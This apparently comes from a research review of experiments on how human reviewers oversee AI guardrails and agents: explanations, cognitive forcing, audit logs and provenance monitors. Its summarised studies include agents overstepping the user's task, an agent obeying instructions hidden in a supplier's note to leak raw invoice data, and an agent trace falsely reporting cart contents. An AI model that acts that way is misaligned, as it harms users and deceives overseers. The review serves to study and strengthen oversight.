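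Independent bodies also hear appeals. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the centre could see the disputed content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions (59%) and upheld 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases (72% of all decisions), the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

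As with CASCADE, the result depends on what is counted. If default decisions are included, platforms lost 88% of cases, but nobody had judged whether those decisions were right. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes over suspensions and received the relevant content in fewer than 150. Some platforms told it they could not find the content that had led to the suspension. If a guardrail operator deletes the text that triggered a block, whoever reviews an appeal against that block will also lack the content needed to judge it.

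### Whether explanations change what users do

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation when moderators removed a post had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

This study was observational. Moderators may have given explanations mainly to users who seemed willing to learn, and those users might have broken fewer rules anyway. The result also concerns people learning what a community allows, whereas a guardrail reviewer has to decide whether the stated reason is correct.

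### Auditors have more to go on than reviewers

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had all 5,000 records, the code, the correct answer for nearly every text, and no other cases waiting. A reviewer usually has one record and little time. If she had opened one of CASCADE's first 24 blocks, she would have seen an attack with a high score and a sensible reason. She could not have noticed from that one case that such blocks stopped after the 48th text, which was the fault.

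She would have had a better chance with the question about the forgotten password, which was plainly harmless and had a recorded reason that contradicted the block. But she would have had to read the record, and she might not have, just as some doctors dismissed a catheter reminder within three seconds.

Brandes uses an invented record to illustrate what careful reading can find. The record is honest and complete, but the decision-maker has applied a rule to a case it doesn't cover. A reader who applies the rule herself will find the mistake. Brandes did not test whether real readers do so.

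Giving people a suggested reason to work from may not make them more careful. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal posts. When an AI assistant suggested one legal category with a short rationale, participants' explanations were no better than those written without help, and could be worse. The participants were filing reports, so guardrail reviewers might respond differently.

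An audit can still help reviewers who never read it, if the operator acts on the findings. For example, stopping CASCADE's output guard from reading inputs would have prevented all 23 mistaken blocks in the 5,000-text test, though it would also have let through four attacks that the guard had stopped by accident.

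## Experiments on showing reviewers a reason for the verdict

A reviewer can't investigate every verdict the way an auditor would, but she can read a short reason shown beside it. A good reason might help her find a mistake in seconds, but it might also persuade her that a mistaken verdict is right. Experimenters have tested for both effects by giving some people a reason and others none. Few of these experiments involved content moderation, and only one of those used professional moderators.

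### Moderators at Snapchat

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (*Explainability and Hate Speech*, 2024) asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts in three sets of 800. In one set, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw a generic explanation, the text of the rule the post supposedly broke. In the remaining set, they saw the post with a structured explanation, with tags on the words that named a target or made, for example, a dehumanising comparison.

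Structured explanations, given as tags, saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. Generic explanations, which showed the rule text, made no measurable difference, perhaps because experienced moderators already know the rules. In a survey afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had used the tags consistently, but only 8% said the same of the rule text.

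Individual moderators varied a lot. Without explanations, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds a post and the slowest 45.03. With structured explanations, nine of the 25 became significantly faster, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, so lack of practice with unfamiliar material may explain the slowdown. With generic explanations, five moderators became faster and seven slower.

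Neither kind of explanation significantly changed moderators' accuracy, but the tags did save them time. Calabrese and colleagues had also planted wrong explanations. In each set, 10% of the posts broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation, and another 10% broke no rule but came with an explanation claiming they did. Only the harmless posts test whether an explanation can lead moderators to a wrong verdict, because the others did break the rules. Accuracy on the harmless posts didn't change significantly either. This is encouraging, although the "right" answers came from crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), who may know less about hate speech than the moderators did.

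The time saving also depends on having good tags. Calabrese and colleagues used tags from human annotators because the best published model for producing them scored only about 53% on a standard accuracy measure. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which wrong explanations from GPT-3 could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hate speech. Snapchat's moderators may have been harder to mislead because they knew the policy well.

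Sekwenz and colleagues also tested a different kind of reason in their experiment on reporting illegal posts, in which the participants were members of the public. Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. For one group, an AI assistant preselected a provision and gave a short reason. Another group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. The assistant was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

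When the assistant was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. Their wrong choices also tended to be legally closer to the right one. People decided faster with a single suggestion when it was correct. A guardrail could show a reviewer the best case for allowing a message and the best case for blocking it, though the reviewer would have more to read.

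### Reasons that raise agreement with wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment, with 1,626 crowdworkers. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose the material so that the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw a reason, given as highlighted words or a written argument.

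On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either the people or the AI alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made no significant difference, with accuracy at 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Explanations of the AI's answer did change what people accepted. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they led people to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would make up for a loss of about five points on the other eight.

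The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on the AI less.

Explanations written by a language model can be more fluent than highlighted words, and an operator can ask for them in any style. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with either no explanation or one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, depending on their group.

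People followed the AI's predictions more often when given an explanation, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Marusich and colleagues had expected the persuasive styles of explanation to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not change significantly. In exploratory analyses, there were signs that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a more convincing explanation is more useful.

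### Making people think before they see the advice

People may accept wrong advice because they see it before they have thought about the case. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by interrupting quick judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 crowdworkers, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a healthier one. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, others had to commit to an answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

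The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing restored a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to bad advice. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice. Judging from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

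Forcing could still be worthwhile if the advice is often wrong. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had responded in the same way, forcing would have raised their overall accuracy from 40% to 47%. So it may suit a queue with many false flags better than one where the guardrail is nearly always right. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one to use.

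Asking reviewers which interface they prefer could lead an operator to pick the wrong one. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, it raised their accuracy under wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

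Forcing may work less well when people edit text. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write training conversations for a customer-support chatbot, using language-model drafts that sometimes contained false statements. Forcing improved the text overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from false statements. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A reviewer who corrects a message altered by a guardrail could make the same mistake, though one who can only uphold or release a block could not.

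### Reasons that are quick to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the theory that people check advice when checking takes little effort. In five studies with 731 people, most participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

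On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path didn't significantly change how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path. Checking a path for crossed walls takes much less work than solving a maze that size. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation, probably because people had to trace each step. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

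In a small exploratory study, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. A guardrail could rarely mark an error this clearly, because the software has to detect where the AI went wrong to turn the path blue, and a guardrail that could detect its own error could correct the verdict.

Explanations also had an advantage in the maze tasks because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. The reason given for a guardrail's verdict can be false without looking false, as were some of the changing word counts given by Shergadwala's stable judges.

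Doctors rarely have a reason they can check so easily. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

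About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The table shows how each kind of help changed the clinicians' accuracy, which was 73.0% without AI.

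| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than without AI.

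The biased models' heatmaps showed that something was wrong, but a clinician who notices that the model was looking at bones learns only that its reasoning was bad. She still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia, whereas someone who sees a path cross a wall knows that the suggested route doesn't work. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a visual explanation raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement over the prediction alone.

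The findings become easier to reconcile if we ask what people had to do to discover that the AI was wrong.

| Reason shown | How to discover a mistake | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path through a large maze | Look for a crossed wall | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Written directions through a maze | Trace every step | No difference from giving no reason |
| Highlighted words in a beer review | Read the rest of the review | People made more mistakes |
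| Heatmap on an X-ray | Diagnose the patient | No significant difference |
| Fluent paragraph about a student | Weigh up the student's details | People followed the AI more often |

A reason seems most likely to expose wrong advice when the mistake is visible in the reason itself, the person knows enough to recognise it, and finding it takes much less work than doing the whole task. Nobody has varied all three conditions in a single experiment, so this remains a hypothesis.

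Some guardrail verdicts would pass this test. CASCADE's output guard blocked a question about resetting a forgotten password because it contained a suspicious word. If the interface had highlighted "password", a reviewer could have seen the mistake at once. Highlighting can't help in the same way when a guardrail misses something harmful, because it hasn't flagged anything to highlight.

### Averages across many experiments

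Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. To compare tasks with different scoring, they expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

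The result depended much more on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from another team's experiment. People scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a hospital should get more from a pharmacist who reviews blocked drug questions than from a general moderator who reads a longer explanation.

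In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

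That doesn't mean people had become better at spotting wrong advice. If an AI is more accurate than its user, an explanation that makes her agree with it more often will raise her accuracy even if she can't tell good advice from bad. The comparison also wasn't experimental, so the studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies from the 2024 review and argue that most gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Only ten of the 74 papers had conditions that told participants whether their answers were correct. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination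 performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the range of plausible values included zero.

None of those studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about them may explain the difference. Feedback alone is evidently not enough for explanations to improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they were right, and explanations still didn't help. Bansal and colleagues did the same, and people seemed to learn to distrust the AI's mistakes only on the book reviews.

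Studies that measure appropriate reliance directly have equally mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 such studies, attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Confidence scores and inconsistent answers

A reviewer can use a confidence score to choose which verdicts to check, though the score doesn't show what is wrong with them. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI made one mistake on the 25 book reviews where it was most confident and seven on the other 25. The split was the same for beer reviews. But the researchers had first adjusted the scores, because the original ones matched the AI's accuracy poorly. An operator would need to do the same for a guardrail, since Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing a reply often reversed even confident "unsafe" verdicts.

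Evidence is mixed on whether people make good use of these scores. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding the AI's confidence to its explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone. The study by Bansal and colleagues can't settle the question, because everyone who got the AI's help saw its confidence.

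Bansal and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide which explanation to show. When confidence was low, the interface highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. They may have learned to doubt the AI without knowing the right answer.

Inconsistent answers could be another warning. When Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for explanations in different styles, its prediction changed in five of 116 cases. They left those cases out of the experiment, so participants never saw the model contradict itself. None of these experiments tested whether people make better decisions when they see that repeated verdicts disagree. Reviewers might also take agreement as proof that a verdict is correct, even though a guardrail such as Llama Guard 4 can make the same mistake on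 every run.

### How a review queue differs from these experiments

Bansal and colleagues chose reviews so that the AI was as likely to mistake a positive review for a negative one as the reverse. In a queue of guardrail flags, the only mistakes are false alarms, and there may be a great many of them. Suppose an explanation makes reviewers five percentage points more likely to uphold any block, right or wrong. In the earlier queue of 20,930 flags, they would uphold about 48 more correct blocks and 999 more mistaken ones. An explanation that made no difference to overall accuracy in the laboratory could therefore do a lot of harm in this queue.

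Most of the participants were also lay people, and results from professionals could be better or worse. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Snapchat's moderators showed no significant sign of being misled by wrong explanations, but a biased model made Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians much less accurate.

According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the 2024 review was one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice. Someone who reviews flags for months might learn which reasons to distrust, or might stop reading the reasons, but a session that short is unlikely to reveal either change.

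Only three of these experiments, those by Calabrese, Sekwenz, Wang and their colleagues, dealt with harmful content. All three were about posts rather than a guardrail's decision to block a request to an AI model. To test reasons for such blocks, researchers would need requests whose right verdict is known. Bansal and colleagues dropped ambiguous reviews to ensure that the right verdicts were known. Doing the same with requests would make the results easier to score, but would leave out many of the cases in which a reviewer most needs a reason.

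## Experiments on logs and provenance in approving agent actions

A person who approves an agent's action has to judge it before it happens, often from a single command. The action's safety may depend on what the agent did ten steps earlier, and several experiments have tested whether a record of those steps helps. In August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people do without such a record, which provides a baseline for judging how much one could help.

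### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also checked how auto mode's classifier handled the same commands.

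Of the 1,053 commands, testers blocked 143 and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6) and both missed 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
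| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so one or two harmless-looking ones could account for the pattern.

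Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits Turan's model of fatigue, but testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter shifts would not prevent most of these approvals.

The trial is a limited comparison of people and software. It counted responses to dangerous commands only, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, though it recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

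The trial is only a starting point for studying audit trails, because it did not compare prompts with and without a record of the agent's earlier actions.

### Adding the history to the prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

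Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made decisions on 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty people used each of four interfaces. The plainest showed a short description of the action. The next added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. Another added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of what the agent had done.

The remaining interface contained the same facts as the log but arranged them by consequence. It quoted the user's instructions at the top, with the file's history and the pending action below. A statement just above the decision buttons connected the history to the action. In the invoice case, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement did not include the fact that this broke the instructions, so she had to judge that herself.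 She could also open the log entries behind the statement.

| | Short description | Exact details | Chronological log | Arranged by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

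People with more information refused slightly more legitimate requests, but they were better at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones. With the short description, they approved legitimate requests 37 percentage points more often than unsafe ones. The gap was 55 points with the log and 62 with the consequence view.

The advantage of the consequence view over the log is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence view and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for task type, task length and request order, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The difference in legitimate approvals is just as unclear. The evidence that the consequence view saved time, about five seconds per decision, is somewhat stronger.

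Hossain and colleagues give no such range for the much larger difference of 22.5 points between the short description and the log. If that difference is about as uncertain as the other one, at roughly 12 points either way, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether the log itself helped is less clear, because the interface that introduced the log also introduced the user's original instructions. A reviewer who has just read "summary totals only" might be suspicious of report.csv without reading any log entries. Separating the two effects would require testing an interface with the instructions but no log. The distinction matters to an operator because quoting one sentence of policy beside a request takes much less work than building a log. Rule text did not help Snapchat's moderators, but the instructions might have helped these volunteers, who were seeing them for the first time.

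Arranging the facts by consequence also didn't help with the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

### What a fuller record costs

Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe. In everyday use the share would be far lower, so the small loss of legitimate approvals would matter more. The table compares each of the richer interfaces with the short description for an agent that makes 100,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, assuming reviewers behave exactly as the volunteers did.

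| | Chronological log | Arranged by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Additional unsafe requests stopped | About 23 | About 31 |
| Additional legitimate requests refused | About 4,160 | About 5,830 |
| Additional reviewing time | About 620 hours | About 470 hours |

For each additional unsafe request they stopped, reviewers would spend about 28 hours with the log or 15 hours with the consequence view, and in either case they would refuse legitimate work nearly 190 times. That might be justified for bank transfers, but hardly for every edit to a draft. The real figures would differ because people who rarely see a dangerous request are likely to approve more requests of every kind. They would refuse less legitimate work but also miss more of the dangers that the record was supposed to reveal.

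Software can use the same provenance without a reviewer. Hossain and colleagues' monitor marks each new file as a descendant of every file the agent read to make it, so report.csv remains linked to the raw invoices whatever its name. In a separate technical test, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 when it used the links between files and 48 when it didn't.

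When the monitor was allowed to block actions by itself, one agent carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 runs instead of 52, and another in seven instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The volunteers reviewed different cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But together with Anthropic's trial, these results suggest that software may make better use of a record than a person does. The monitor could block actions it recognises as unsafe and send a reviewer the cases where its record is incomplete.

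The volunteers saw only correct statements about consequences. If the monitor misses a link, a reviewer could read a false statement and approve the request with more confidence than before. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up experiment with deliberately wrong statements. Three earlier studies from Microsoft Research give some idea of what such an experiment might find.

### When the record repeats the agent's mistake

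*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary trace, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

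Another participant was ordering a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study tried three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may just have been easier. People who missed an error often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right website and follow a sensible plan but misread one number, and an overview of the process will not show that mistake.

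For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The table's counts of errors found and correct answers accepted can be calculated from the published averages.

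| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people recognised an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The redesign did not help people find any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more correct answers. They found errors about 41 seconds faster, but with so few participants that could be chance. Their confidence when they missed an error rose, but the rise is only just distinguishable from no change.

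With the new interface, people's confidence averaged 4.23 when they found an error and was higher when they missed one. If a company let its most confident reviewers skip a second check, it could skip that check in the cases that needed it.

The checklist may explain part of this. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these ticks may have raised confidence.

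In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a separate recorder logged the agent's actual tool calls, and the log always contained the decisive fact. That may be why a fuller record improved decisions there but not in the Magentic-UI experiment. The tasks also differed, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had to compare an action with a written instruction, while Magentic-UI's reviewers had to decide whether an answer about the outside world was true. These reviewers could also search the web, and several redid the whole task, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces.

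### Provenance, trust and effort

Most of an agent's log is irrelevant to any one decision. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined the logs of 96 web tasks and found that a reader needed only 297 of the 1,177 steps to check the answers. The others included loading home pages, scrolling and failed searches. Their system, also called HANSEL, picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and reopens them with the same search terms and filters. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, the user can see this and correct the search there.

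In a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort needed for checking. But that comparison includes only tasks people completed correctly, so it does not show that they caught more mistakes. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. A mistake on one of those pages would be harder to find than in the full log, because the user would have no reason to look for it.

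More detailed provenance can also change people's attitudes without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. One interface showed ordinary source citations. The other also showed which of the model's claims had no support in the papers and which of the papers' claims the model had left out. Participants trusted the model significantly less after using the detailed interface, but they changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept the model's wording to avoid a mentally tiring task.

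PaperTrail's users felt more cautious but edited no more than before, and Magentic-UI's reviewers felt more confident without finding more errors. These results are a reason not to judge an audit trail by a survey, although the amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, since an editor may only need to delete one false sentence. Demand for records is also weak evidence that they help. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.9% of software practitioners wanted audit logs or other lasting information about what their agents had done, but this doesn't show whether they would use it to catch mistakes.

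### Approvals that look sound in the log

Readers of an audit trail could also give too much credit to approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

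One group reviewed all 18 actions and approved 40% of the seven that overreached. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven overreaching ones, and approved 46% of those seven. Filtering out harmless actions therefore didn't make people stricter, even though it raised the share of overreaching actions from 39% to 70%. However, the filter removed only eight actions, and fatigue was probably not a problem in an 11-minute study.

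A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Their options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the agent acted, and they then approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about. That rate is high partly because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it. But this group also blocked the least overreach overall, at about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited some of the third group later than the others, which weakens the comparison.

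In the third group, the agent carried out 148 actions that the user had not requested, and a person had approved 133 of them. An auditor would find a rule the user had written and, in nine cases out of ten, an explicit approval. Both entries would be accurate, but the auditor could tell that the agent had gone beyond its task only if the record also contained the original request. Some of these approvals may still have been sensible. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not obviously unwelcome.

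Even without a log, Yan's participants stopped far more of the unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Plain descriptions may have helped, since many people find shell commands hard to interpret. The proportion of bad requests may also matter, because Yan's participants and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw them constantly, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. None of these experiments varied only that proportion, so it is unclear how much of a log's benefit would remain when almost every request is harmless.

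### The missing test of reproducible verdicts

Provenance has had the most direct tests of the three proposed remedies. Hossain and colleagues' log also showed how the agent had changed files. This makes it similar to a transformation log, but it recorded the agent's changes rather than a guardrail's. No published experiment appears to have shown reviewers whether a guardrail's verdict is reproducible and then measured whether this helped them judge the verdict more accurately.

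The closest experiment is *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025). Its 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each used a version that showed one GPT-4 answer to a question and a version that showed ten. Seeing ten answers did not significantly change their ratings of their trust in the model or their workload. With so few people, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect, and it did not measure whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

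The interviews suggest people would interpret repeatability differently. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another said that conflicting answers showed the model had no idea. A third thought the varied answers made the model seem knowledgeable.

One question, a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother, shows why it is risky to trust agreement among answers. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but eight of the ten answers in one display began by naming Keira.

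*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that consistent answers can be wrong. It collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each case. In one set of results on the science questions, the model's answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A guardrail's verdicts might be right more often, since many of its cases are easier, but Llama Guard 4 also repeated most of its mistakes.

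Disagreement may be more useful to show. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), inconsistencies within a model's explanation can make people less likely to rely on a wrong answer. Those inconsistencies were inside a single response, so the finding might not extend to verdicts that differ between reruns. An experimenter could test this by showing reviewers some verdicts with the results of ten reruns and others without. The set would have to include wrong verdicts that recur in every rerun, because those are the cases where showing the results could do harm.

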